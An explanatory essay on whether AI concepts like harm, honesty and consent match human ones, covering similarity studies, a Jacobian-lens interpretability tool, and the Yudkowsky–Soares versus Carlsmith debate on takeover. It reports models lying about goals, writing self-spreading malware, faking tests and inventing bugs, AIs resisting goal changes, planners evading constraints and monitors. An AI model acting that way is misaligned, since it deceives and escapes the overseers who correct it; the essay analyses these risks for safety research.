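For the experiments with human data, Wynn and colleagues took 50 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection of ethical examples about justice. The actions include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi after the ride, and asking a police officer for directions. One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten values, with 20 people for each value.

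The machine similarities came from 20 language models. Sixteen turn text into vectors, and the researchers measured the distances between those vectors. They asked the other four, all GPT models, for similarity ratings. None of the 20 matched the human table very closely. Correlations with it ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

The same simple learner then used each model's table in a multi-armed bandit task, which resembles choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. At each of 1,000 steps, the learner picked one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25 and received a reward close to that action's average human rating. It had to learn the value by trial and error, and any bad action it picked counted against it. Afterwards it chose from the other 25 actions, again ten at a time, and had to rely on what it had already learned.

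The table below shows how strongly human-like similarities correlated with good choices among these 25 new actions. One column uses only similarities between learned actions, and the other uses only similarities between a learned action and a new one.

| Value | Learned–learned pairs | Learned–new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Morality | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.45 | 0.75 |
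| Social status | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, learners with more human-like similarities chose better, and the links to new actions mattered more than the links among old ones, as the algebra had predicted. The exception was difficulty, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because how hard an action is depends on who does it, so there is less of a shared standard to learn.

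The benefit was smaller during the learning phase, when the learner could remember which actions had gone badly. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarities even took slightly more actions rated below 50. But most of these extra actions were rated only just below 50, and the same learners took far fewer of the worst actions.

The learner was the same each time and only the table changed, which makes it less likely that the correlation across models has some other cause, such as better models being better at everything. The researchers also blended each model's table step by step with the human one, and performance improved for every model. They then built a table that counted two actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of characters. On the new actions, the learner using this table chose something people rated below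 50 for honesty about 547 times in 1,000, compared with 75 times when it used the human table.

The case that similarity structure matters for learning values is therefore quite good, at least for this kind of learner. But people may rate stealing a quarter as similar to cheating a taxi driver partly because both are wrong. If so, the table of human similarities already gives the learner some of the answers. This would make the result less surprising but no less relevant, since a machine that groups actions as people do would have the same advantage.

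The frozen similarities are a bigger limitation. Wynn and colleagues fixed each table in advance to isolate its effect, so the learner could only adjust how it scored actions. A neural network normally changes its similarities as it trains. With enough examples about permission, a network that judges similarity by publicness could learn to move voice copying closer to the diary. Training could also make the similarities worse, and something like this may be involved in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. The experiments show how a given set of similarities affects learning, but not how long a network would keep a bad set.

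When the researchers let nine language models choose the actions directly, with no separate learner, most of the models averaged less than one immoral action per run, and the correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and its reward was only 0.1. The models had presumably already learned from people that stealing from shopkeepers is wrong, so any harm from similarities that differ from people's would have to appear in harder cases. The actions also came from a single category of ethical examples, the raters were English speakers in the United States, and consent was not among the ten values.

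The experiments don't test the effect of strict format. The learner received only a table of similarities, so rotating a model's vectors beforehand would not have changed any result.

### Right boundary, wrong neighbours

Evidence from vision suggests that a system can draw a category boundary in the right place without having even roughly the right similarities. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025 by a team led from Google DeepMind, compared human and machine similarity judgments. People and image models saw three pictures at a time and had to pick the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example from this work with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the models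 pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

The researchers wrote three kinds of question. Some compared broadly different things, some compared things within one category, and some asked which picture fell outside a category the other two shared. Guessing would score 33%. The researchers then retrained the models on human-like judgments and tested them again.

| Kind of question | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
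|---|---|---|---|
| Across broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The image classifier ViT-B had the lowest score on broad categories, 36%, which is barely better than chance. Yet all the classifiers scored at least 82% on category boundaries. ViT-B could identify what belonged to a category but was very poor at placing related categories near each other. For instance, it placed lizards close to certain plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

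A machine whose concept of consent was like this would be in the lookalike machine's position, with voice copying next to the wrong neighbours.

To correct the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues started from a large collection of human odd-one-out choices among three images. The collection covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a big model directly without it losing much of what it had learned. So they froze one strong model and trained a small adapter on top of it, which stretched and recombined the model's existing features until its choices resembled people's. This "teacher" matched human choices 61.7% of the time, close to the maximum of about 66.7% set by disagreement among people. They then used the teacher to generate millions of new judgments about a million images, and retrained the other models on those judgments. On the broad comparisons, the retrained models matched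 the majority's choice more often than individual people agreed with one another. They also became uncertain about the triplets that people took a long time to judge.

The change improved the models' performance on other tasks as well as their match with human judgments. When the models had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, performance rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose on every benchmark where the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, which is a form of distribution shift. On a set of natural photographs that tend to fool models but not people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, about as much as with methods designed for that problem. One possible reason is that a model that represents lizards as similar to fruit, when given a picture of a lizard as an example of "animal", will tend to extend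 the label to fruit rather than to birds and dogs, as the person intended.

This is fairly strong evidence that human similarities help a network generalize to new cases, and unlike Wynn and colleagues' learners, these networks changed their similarities in training. The study used pictures of objects, so it applies to harm or consent by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable in one respect, because people decided which pictures counted as animals just as they decide what counts as consent, and grouping things as people do should help in both cases.

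However, being more human-like is not always better. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues covers several counterexamples. Object-recognition models that perform better often match human judgments less well. In one study, models very close to humans and models very far from them could both generalize from a few examples, while those in the middle did worst. A developer therefore can't assume that each step toward more human-like similarities will improve a model's learning.

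Training on language also doesn't seem to have removed the difference in vision. Two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did as well as or slightly better than the better image models on these questions, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Reading a concept in order to check it

The engineer who lost track of privacy after the rotation has a different reason to care about format, even when the encoding changes no verdicts. Nobody can test every case, so developers would like to read a system's concepts and work out what it would do in the rest. An engineer who could see that the public-is-permitted machine based its verdicts on publicness would expect it to get the holiday photograph wrong before such a case came up.

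The legibility of a machine's internal format matters for safety because people decide which machines to release based on what they know about them. If people can spot a bad concept in one format but not in another, more machines with bad concepts will be released in the unreadable format. This is true even though legibility doesn't make any single machine safer. It changes only what people know about the machine, and an unreadable machine with good verdicts is as safe as a readable one.

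Researchers can do some of this checking without examining a model's internals, by prompting it to judge which cases are similar, as Wynn and colleagues did with the GPT models. But its answers are also behaviour, and the similarities in them may not be the ones that guide its other choices.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an attempt to read concepts from the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. It can then list the words that the model is ready to output at a given moment, whether or not it ever outputs them.

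The lens can detect a concept of harm in use. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol and their pain was gone. When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, a standard amount, the lens's top words included "safe". When it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". These words appeared while the model was still processing the user's sentence, before it started its reply.

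The readings also reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. Researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" was near the top of the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

The lens can read only a small part of how the model encodes a concept. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's encoding into a part made up of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6 or 7% of the variation. But when they swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainder at the same strength, this happened in only 5% of trials.

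Format can differ within a single system, because the same information can be present in a form the model can talk about or in one it can't. When the model was given a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word, it chose a word that fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked instead when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model read the same passage. The model had the information both times, but different operations could use it, which is the kind of difference format is supposed to make.

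The distinction also affected honesty. The researchers trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write short reflections on ethical principles when interrupted and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" now appeared in the lens before it answered. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, the score rose back to 0.22. Haiku surely had some concept of honesty before the training, since it could write the reflections, but the concept affected its behavior much more once it was active in this readable form.

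These results make the lens look useful for checking a system's values. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer an ordinary request for a program to validate credit card numbers. In a normal version of the model, the lens showed words like "code" and "request".

A clean lens reading doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest lens patterns, the model could barely answer questions that took several unspoken steps, but it could still tell, almost as well as before, whether a text was positive or negative and whether a sentence was grammatical. A model may come to sort actions into "consented" and "not consented" automatically in the same way, and the lens could then miss how it does so. The researchers warn that bad behaviour might also become automatic if training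 reinforces it enough, and they don't think monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. However, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

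### Legible concepts come first

Interpretability researchers find the concepts that their tools and vocabulary let them find. They have found many concepts in networks that people recognize, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that networks mostly use human concepts.

Suppose a network uses 1,000 concepts, of which 200 have a close human counterpart. Researchers find 60% of those 200, because they know what to look for and recognize them on sight, but only 5% of the other 800. Their catalogue then holds 120 concepts with a close human counterpart and 40 without one. Human-like concepts make up three quarters of the catalogue but only one fifth of the concepts in the network.

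The numbers are invented, but the Jacobian lens has this kind of bias. By design, it can only name concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues also report that some readings make no sense to them. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something meaningful they don't recognize.

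The other 93% of a concept's encoding is not necessarily alien. The patterns outside the lens's reach seem to deal largely with grammar and bookkeeping, which could be hard to name but harmless. The selection effect makes the catalogue a less reliable sample of what is in the network, but we can't use it to estimate how much the catalogue leaves out.

The selection effect is most troublesome for concepts that nearly match a human one. English has no word for the public-is-permitted machine's concept, "agreed to or public". A lens that outputs only single words might return "consent", because that is the word the machine would use. An engineer who saw "consent" in many cases could reasonably conclude that the machine had the human concept, and would discover the difference only by testing a case like the holiday photograph.

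## Category boundaries: how much disagreement safety can tolerate

People disagree slightly about what counts as honest. One person may think that praising a friend's bad cooking is a lie while another thinks it is good manners, yet the two can still trust each other. A machine whose concepts nearly match ours might be trustworthy in the same way. But an AI can act on a far larger scale than a person, and some writers think that for a powerful enough system, a near match is almost as bad as no match at all.

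The best-known version of this worry comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth.

### From strange drives to a worthless world

Carlsmith sets out their central argument roughly like this:

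1. Training by anything like current methods gives AIs a tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that an AI with such drives would most prefer is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and turn it into whatever it most prefers.
4. So if we build superintelligent AIs this way, we will end up with a worthless world.

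Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise in the book's online supplement. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they point out that an AI that deeply wants to help will usually behave just like an AI with odd drives that happen to favour helping, so we can tell the two apart only in edge cases. The troubling edge cases they list include an early version of Claude Opus 4 lying about its goals and trying to write self-spreading malware, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking tests on hard coding problems. They compare these AIs to our ancestors, whom evolution "trained" to pass on their genes, which people did quite reliably until they invented birth control.

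*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that everything on the list is distinctly human. The reply has a point about the word "alien", since people lie and cheat too, but the argument doesn't need that word. As Carlsmith notes, the argument is a version of an older one, which requires only that an AI's motivations are not exactly right. An AI that cheats meets this condition even if it cheats the way people do.

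Carlsmith has doubts about the first premise. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about genetic fitness because nobody had the concept until recently, whereas a language model learns what "honesty" means early in training. Still, he finds it plausible that AIs will have strange motivations, and he grants the premise to see what follows.

The second premise goes back to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single component could make the future almost worthless. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might work out the best possible day and then repeat it forever.

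A small example shows how a modest error can have such a large effect. Suppose a town has 100 plots, with homes on 20, gardens on another 20, and nothing on the rest. People need both, so they value a plan by multiplying the number of homes by the number of gardens. A machine adds them instead, counting 1.1 for each home and 1 for each garden. If the machine may fill only ten more plots, it builds ten homes. People value the result at 30 × 20 = 600, which is 4% less than the 25 × 25 = 625 they would get from five more of each. If the machine may rearrange the whole town, it chooses 100 homes and no gardens, because this scores 110 on its measure and an even split scores only 105, but people value that plan at 100 × 0 = 0.

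But a machine whose values are "not exactly right" doesn't always ruin the town as the first one does, even when it controls everything. Suppose a second machine multiplies homes by gardens, as people do, but gives homes slightly too much weight by raising their number to the power of 1.1. Given all 100 plots, it chooses 52 homes and 48 gardens, which people value at 2,496 out of a possible 2,500.

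In an earlier essay on the fragility of value, Carlsmith complains that nobody has said carefully enough when two similar sets of values diverge under pressure. He thinks the fragility argument, as it stands, might apply to most people's values as well. For example, some of his friends would accept a future of pleasant experiences inside a machine, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a future that has lost its value.

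Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on near misses, though. They call the AI that lacks only novelty implausible, and they deny that an AI's values have to be impossibly perfect. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that current technology is too bad to come that close. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but to be maximized by outcomes very different from the ones we hoped for, so the first town planner is the better model of his view.

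They also don't think that an AI that cared about us a little would give us a little of what we want. It would have to care in the right way, and there are many wrong ways. For example, a very powerful AI that wanted people to get what they want might draw the boundary of "people" in the wrong place, counting all life forms nearly equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

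The third premise depends on that power. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nearly every choice a superintelligence makes will be extreme, because it will have options that no human or AI has ever had. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but objects to how they get from strange drives to takeover. They reason that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, which will make it want more matter and energy. That reasoning shows only that the AI would have some interest in taking over, which other motivations could outweigh if an attempt might fail or if the AI is strongly averse to the steps involved.

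Carlsmith also thinks that developers should try to build an AI that follows instructions safely and turns down chances to seize power, rather than one whose favourite world would be a good one. He roughly equates the first kind with a "corrigible" AI, and hopes that such systems, if they had intermediate capability, could then help with the harder research. Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful about this too. Their *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* says that even in the most optimistic case developers will have to improve an AI's goals step by step, and that a smart AI will by default resist having its goals changed. Their *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that if AIs proposed solutions to the alignment problem, people couldn't tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

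### Honesty and schmonesty

If an AI's main job is to reject certain actions, its concepts may not need to be exactly right. Carlsmith argues for this by imagining two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but departs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI really cares about schmonesty, so it isn't pretending. Suppose the honest AI is safe partly because it refuses to lie even when a lie would gain it power. Is the schmonest AI dangerous?

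How much an AI's concept of honesty can safely differ from ours depends on where the two differ. An AI that tried to be honest but counted the lines of a play as lies would refuse to write dialogue for a villain, which would be inconvenient for playwrights but harmless. Another AI's concept might match ours except in log files that normally only other programs read, where it wouldn't count a false entry as a lie. If people rely on those logs to find out what the AI has been doing, this difference could be disastrous, even though it affects far fewer of the AI's statements than the first one does.

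Carlsmith compares the two AIs to two honest people, Bob and Sally, who agree about honesty in nearly all everyday cases but would disagree about some strange hypothetical ones. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the difference between their concepts makes you slightly less certain about Bob, but it gives you no good reason to expect him to deceive you. Similarly, schmonesty might match honesty on the unfamiliar cases that matter, just as it matched honesty in training.

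This seems logically right, since two concepts can differ without differing dangerously. It is less informative about how likely a safe overlap is. Because Bob and Sally are both human, they probably agree about many cases they have never discussed. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that when we imagine how an innocent-sounding wish might turn out, we forget how many values we invisibly share with other people. Carlsmith accepts that AI concepts may vary more than human ones, and regards whether they vary too much as a quantitative question. He also stipulates that the first AI is safe, so the thought experiment can't show that honesty would be enough to restrain a real system.

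### Unfamiliar cats and the most cat-like cat

Carlsmith thinks that a rough concept is good enough for some tasks and not for others. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of cats can still do well at recognizing cats in photographs unlike any in its training data, because its concept gets few of them wrong. Producing the most cat-like image possible demands a more accurate concept, since the image has to score higher than every other image. If the classifier mistakenly scores some pattern of stripes higher than any cat, the result will be that pattern.

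It isn't obvious how to test this on current systems. When Carlsmith asked for a maximally cat-like picture, he got a reasonable cat. But he suspects that asking is the wrong method, just as asking people won't necessarily reveal what would taste best to them. A better test might be to search directly for the image that a network most confidently classifies as a cat.

He thinks that safe behaviour should be more like classification. Suppose an AI has to choose a sales pitch. If it uses honesty as a filter, it discards the pitches it considers dishonest and picks the most persuasive of the rest. If it maximizes honesty, it looks for the most honest pitch imaginable, which might consist of pages of disclaimers. To filter, the AI only has to classify each pitch correctly as honest or dishonest, whereas to maximize, it needs a concept of honesty that still makes sense at the extreme.

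A filter of this kind applies to the action the AI is considering now. An AI that tried to minimize the total number of lies might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow, but an AI that filters out lies would not, even if it foresaw that it would tell those five itself.

Carlsmith advises against making such a filter absolute, because an AI can seldom be certain that a statement isn't a lie. If avoiding lies takes priority over everything else, the AI may focus on reducing the probability of a lie from 0.1% to 0.01%, and then further. It would then be maximizing honesty again and wouldn't produce a useful sales pitch. He therefore prefers constraints with a limited weight, strong enough to outweigh the attractions of power but not so strong that the AI avoids saying anything.

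Even maximizing a concept may not be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The most honest action and the most schmonest action might be very different, but neither is likely to involve taking over the world. Power is useful mainly for pursuing long-term outcomes, and an AI that aims only to make its next action as honest as possible isn't pursuing one. Carlsmith notes an exception: if developers rely on the concept to restrain an AI that *is* pursuing a long-term outcome, an error in the concept may allow something dangerous. This exception seems to cover many real cases.

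He therefore wants an argument for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. It would have to show that if one set of criteria makes an advanced AI behave safely in new situations, a slightly different set that produces the same behaviour in training would probably lead it to seek power catastrophically. He thinks nobody has given such an argument. Its absence leaves a gap in the case for doom, but doesn't show that corrigibility is robust.

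### Pictures made to fool a classifier

Carlsmith's main evidence that odd concepts can be good enough comes from image classifiers. An adversarial image is one altered, often invisibly, to make a model misclassify it. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith gave the example of a picture of a gorilla that a classifier takes for a school bus because of a faint pattern like static over the image. People still see a gorilla, so the classifier must be using something other than our concept. Yet classifiers work decently on ordinary pictures they have never seen, and he thinks AI alignment might turn out the same way.

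A toy classifier shows how both things can be true at once. Suppose it gives each of a picture's 10,000 pixels a weight of +1 or −1, multiplies each weight by the pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1), and adds up the results. If the total is above 0, it answers "cat". A certain photograph of a cat scores 20. Now change the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, which is too little for anyone to notice. If each change is up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about

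0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

The classifier still answers "cat". But if somebody chooses each change so as to lower the score, the changes all add up, and the score falls by

0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

The score is now −80, so the classifier no longer detects a cat. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a classifier can be almost unaffected by random changes and still fail badly when someone searches for its weaknesses.

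Image models also differ from people when nobody is trying to fool them. In odd-one-out tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, most of the models did much better on category boundaries than on comparisons across broad categories. This supports Carlsmith's view that a model can be quite unlike us and still classify reliably.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite jailbreaks, strange prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, as evidence of what AIs would do in new environments. Barnett and colleagues think such adversarial inputs are a poor guide to the future, because there is no reason to expect the world to choose a superintelligence's inputs with the aim of fooling it. This is a fair reply about many inputs, although fraudsters and hostile governments will surely choose some. But it overlooks the options that an AI generates for itself. A system that tries thousands of plans and keeps the one that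 scores best is choosing its own filter's inputs, much as an attacker chooses changes to a photograph to fool an image classifier.

### The arithmetic of search

After Carlsmith's talk, an audience member said that image classifiers learn but don't search, whereas more capable AIs may search through many possible actions and be much more likely to come across odd ones. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how an AI will generalize.

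Suppose that a machine's concept of honesty disagrees with ours on 0.1% of the options it might consider. We can call these options the gap. One random option falls in the gap with a probability of 0.001. If the machine considers *n* independent options, the probability that at least one of them falls in the gap is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Options considered | Chance that at least one is in the gap |
|---|---|
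| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A better concept helps, but more search can cancel the improvement. If developers shrink the gap to 0.01%, the risk is back at 63% for a machine that considers 10,000 options.

However, a machine that finds an option in the gap won't necessarily take it. Suppose that everything in the gap is dishonest but gets through the machine's filter, and that the machine takes whichever permitted option scores best on its task. If options in the gap score no better than the others, every permitted option is equally likely to score best, so the machine takes one from the gap only about 0.1% of the time, whether it considers ten options or ten million. If every option in the gap scores better than every honest option, the machine takes one whenever it finds one, which happens 63% of the time with 1,000 options. The amount of search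 therefore matters much more when options in the gap score better than honest ones.

Suppose a publisher tells the public-is-permitted machine to produce an audiobook as cheaply as possible, and to use no one's voice without their consent. Hiring a narrator costs money, while using recordings she has posted online is free. The machine mistakes posting a recording for consenting to its use, which is exactly the mistake that saves money here, so it will probably copy her voice even if it considers only a few options.

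The option must also be dangerous, and most dishonest sales pitches are not catastrophic. If only one option in 1,000 within the gap is dangerous, and the dangerous ones score no better than the rest of the gap, the 63% falls to 0.06%. But if the system has an ambitious long-term goal, the most dangerous options in the gap may also be among the highest-scoring, because control over money, computers and people would help with almost any such goal.

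The calculation assumes that the options are independent, which real plans rarely are. A planner often starts with one promising plan and improves it through small changes. A thousand versions of the same plan may all lie far from the gap, in which case the extra search adds little risk. But if the plan scores better the closer it gets to the gap, each improvement will move it closer until it is inside.

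By the same arithmetic, developers who test the machine on 1,000 random cases have a 37% chance of missing a gap of 0.1% entirely. They can do better by also searching for gaps, especially in cases where a wrong verdict would be advantageous. Carlsmith points out that evolution involved almost no testing of this kind. Prehistoric people were never given contraceptives to see what they would do, whereas developers can test an AI in all sorts of artificial situations before they release it.

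### Getting around a constraint

If a constraint rules out a planner's best plan, the planner will move on to the next best, which may be nearly as bad. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". For example, an AI whose goal is to get a customer's money, but which is forbidden to lie, could mislead him with carefully chosen truths. If its developers forbid that too, it might hide an important sentence deep in a long contract. Each time, it looks for a plan just outside the boundary of a forbidden concept, such as "lie" or "mislead".

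Small differences in concepts make this problem worse because they add loopholes that the developers don't know about. But a perfect match wouldn't solve it. Carlsmith observes that if an AI has enough different ways to take over the world, at least one of them probably involves no lying, even by the strictest human standard. The developers would then be mistaken to rely on honesty alone to prevent a takeover.

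Developers could add other constraints. If three separate filters each miss 1% of dangerous plans and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous plan in a million gets past all three. An AI that tried a million such plans would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If all three filters learned from the same examples and miss the same plans, the second and third add nothing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can identify many of the worst kinds of behaviour in advance and forbid them. He also thinks it might be possible to instruct an AI directly to behave corrigibly, instead of listing every forbidden act.

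Developers can also limit the plans available to the AI. A filter with a gap can still be safe if the AI can't do anything that falls into the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach will fail for a superintelligence, since it will constantly face situations radically unlike its training and invent options that nobody foresaw. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious damage, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know a person well before trusting them with an important job, and then not giving them a drug that alters their intelligence on the first day of work.

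The strength of this reply depends on whether AI developers work in that order. It is more convincing when each system is a little more capable than the last than when a system suddenly becomes much more capable, and Carlsmith himself thinks a sudden jump would be scarier. He also says that relying on powerful AIs with strange motivations might work but would be extremely dangerous.

### Learning the wrong values from the right behaviour

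A mistake about concepts can also do harm earlier, while a system is still learning what people want. One way to learn this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches what someone does and infers which goals would explain it. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show how an observer can infer the wrong goals by assuming that the person sees the world as the observer does.

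In their example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through a building. She doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut concludes that she prefers fast food. The observer gets her preferences backwards because the two disagree about whether the building belongs in the category "places you can walk through".

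Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses Bayes' rule, which can be written as

P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that someone with those values would behave that way, and the second is how plausible the values seemed beforehand. To calculate the first term, the observer normally assumes that the person is planning with an accurate picture of what each action will do. Rane and colleagues replace this with a construal, a simplified picture that the person may be using, and infer both things together:

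P(values, construal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values, construal) × P(values, construal).

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 95% of the time, Alice goes to her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach, and that an observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer the bakery or fast food. In one town the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In two other towns it is in a courtyard behind an unlocked building, and she has fast food both times.

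If the observer assumes she knows about the unlocked buildings, the probability of these three trips is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 if she prefers the bakery, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 if she prefers fast food, so the observer ends up 95% sure she prefers fast food.

Now suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that Alice doesn't know about them. If she doesn't know, she would have gone to the fast-food restaurants in the last two towns whatever she preferred, so only the first trip is informative. The probability of the three trips is then 0.95 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 if she prefers fast food. Averaging over whether she knows gives about 0.476 for the bakery and 0.048 for fast food. This observer is 91% sure that she prefers the bakery, after watching the same trips.

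More data of the same kind won't correct the first observer's mistake, because every further trip to a town with a hidden shortcut will make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

Rane and colleagues ran a similar test in simple mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and large blue blocks with lighter squares, called notches, that a person could walk through. Some simulated people used the notches, while others treated each block as solid. In the hard case, a person preferred the pink goal but treated the blocks as solid, and so reached it in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the person's construal of the maze correctly identified the preference for pink.

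The researchers then showed 100 people the same routes and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker had realized the notches were open. In the hard case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the three easier cases. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the results of the method that accounted for construals, and at 0.76 with those of the standard method.

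This is good evidence that people can take someone else's misunderstanding into account, but the two correlations rest on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so some goals might seem inaccessible to them. The researchers also built the two possible construals into the successful method, and an observer can't infer a construal it has never thought of. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and that a simple hard-coded model wouldn't be enough.

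Mistakes of this kind could also happen outside a maze. Rane and colleagues note that some people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, so an observer shouldn't assume they are uninterested. Similarly, the audiobook narrator may have posted her recordings before she knew a program could learn to copy her voice. An AI that assumes she knew could conclude that she doesn't mind, and then learn a mistaken concept of consent from thousands of people like her.

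Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage. They compare how well a learner performs when it takes the person's construal into account with how well it performs when it doesn't. The difference in performance can be at most

γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch).

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future rewards count. The mismatch measures how far what the person expects an action to do differs from what it would actually do. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor γ / (1 − γ)² rises from 90 to 9,900, so the same misunderstanding can do far more harm to a learner that gives distant rewards more weight.

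The formula uses the largest mismatch at any place, not the average. A single door that Alice wrongly believes is locked is enough to make that mismatch as large as possible, even if she and the observer agree about every other building. Yet the observer would still learn what she likes if they disagreed about a hundred buildings she would never need to walk through. For the same reason, the percentage of cases on which a machine agrees with people is a poor measure of safety. An AI that refuses to write villains may disagree with us about honesty far more often than one that treats false log entries as acceptable, but the second is the one to worry about, especially if it searches hard for plans and a false entry would help.

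## Why concepts such as harm and consent are hard to extend to new cases

An AI that accepts false log entries is clearly mistaken about honesty, because people already agree that such entries are lies. People often have no agreed answer for new kinds of cases. A machine might still extend a concept to those cases as people would, if the structure of the world led every good learner to extend it the same way. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has made the best-known argument for relying on that structure, although he doubts that it extends as far as human values.

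### Trees and values

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) starts by observing that neural networks trained only to make predictions often develop a simple internal marker for trees, sometimes a single neuron. This is surprising because a perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees without having any such marker.

Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a concept that summarizes the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk matters only nearby, because noise soon drowns out its effects. Suppose a stadium holds 10,000 fans, each making one unit of sound, and the wind randomly adds or removes about 100 units before the sound reaches a town a mile away. If one fan falls silent, the change of 1 unit is lost in the wind, but if half of them do, the drop of 5,000 is obvious. Anyone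 predicting what this town or a different one will hear needs the total, but not who made which sound. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, people and networks converge on many of the same concepts for this reason.

In 2020, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple encoding of human values. He thought values might be part of the information in the concept "human", much as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". Even if the encoding existed, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training would make an AI act on those values. He gave the whole approach about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

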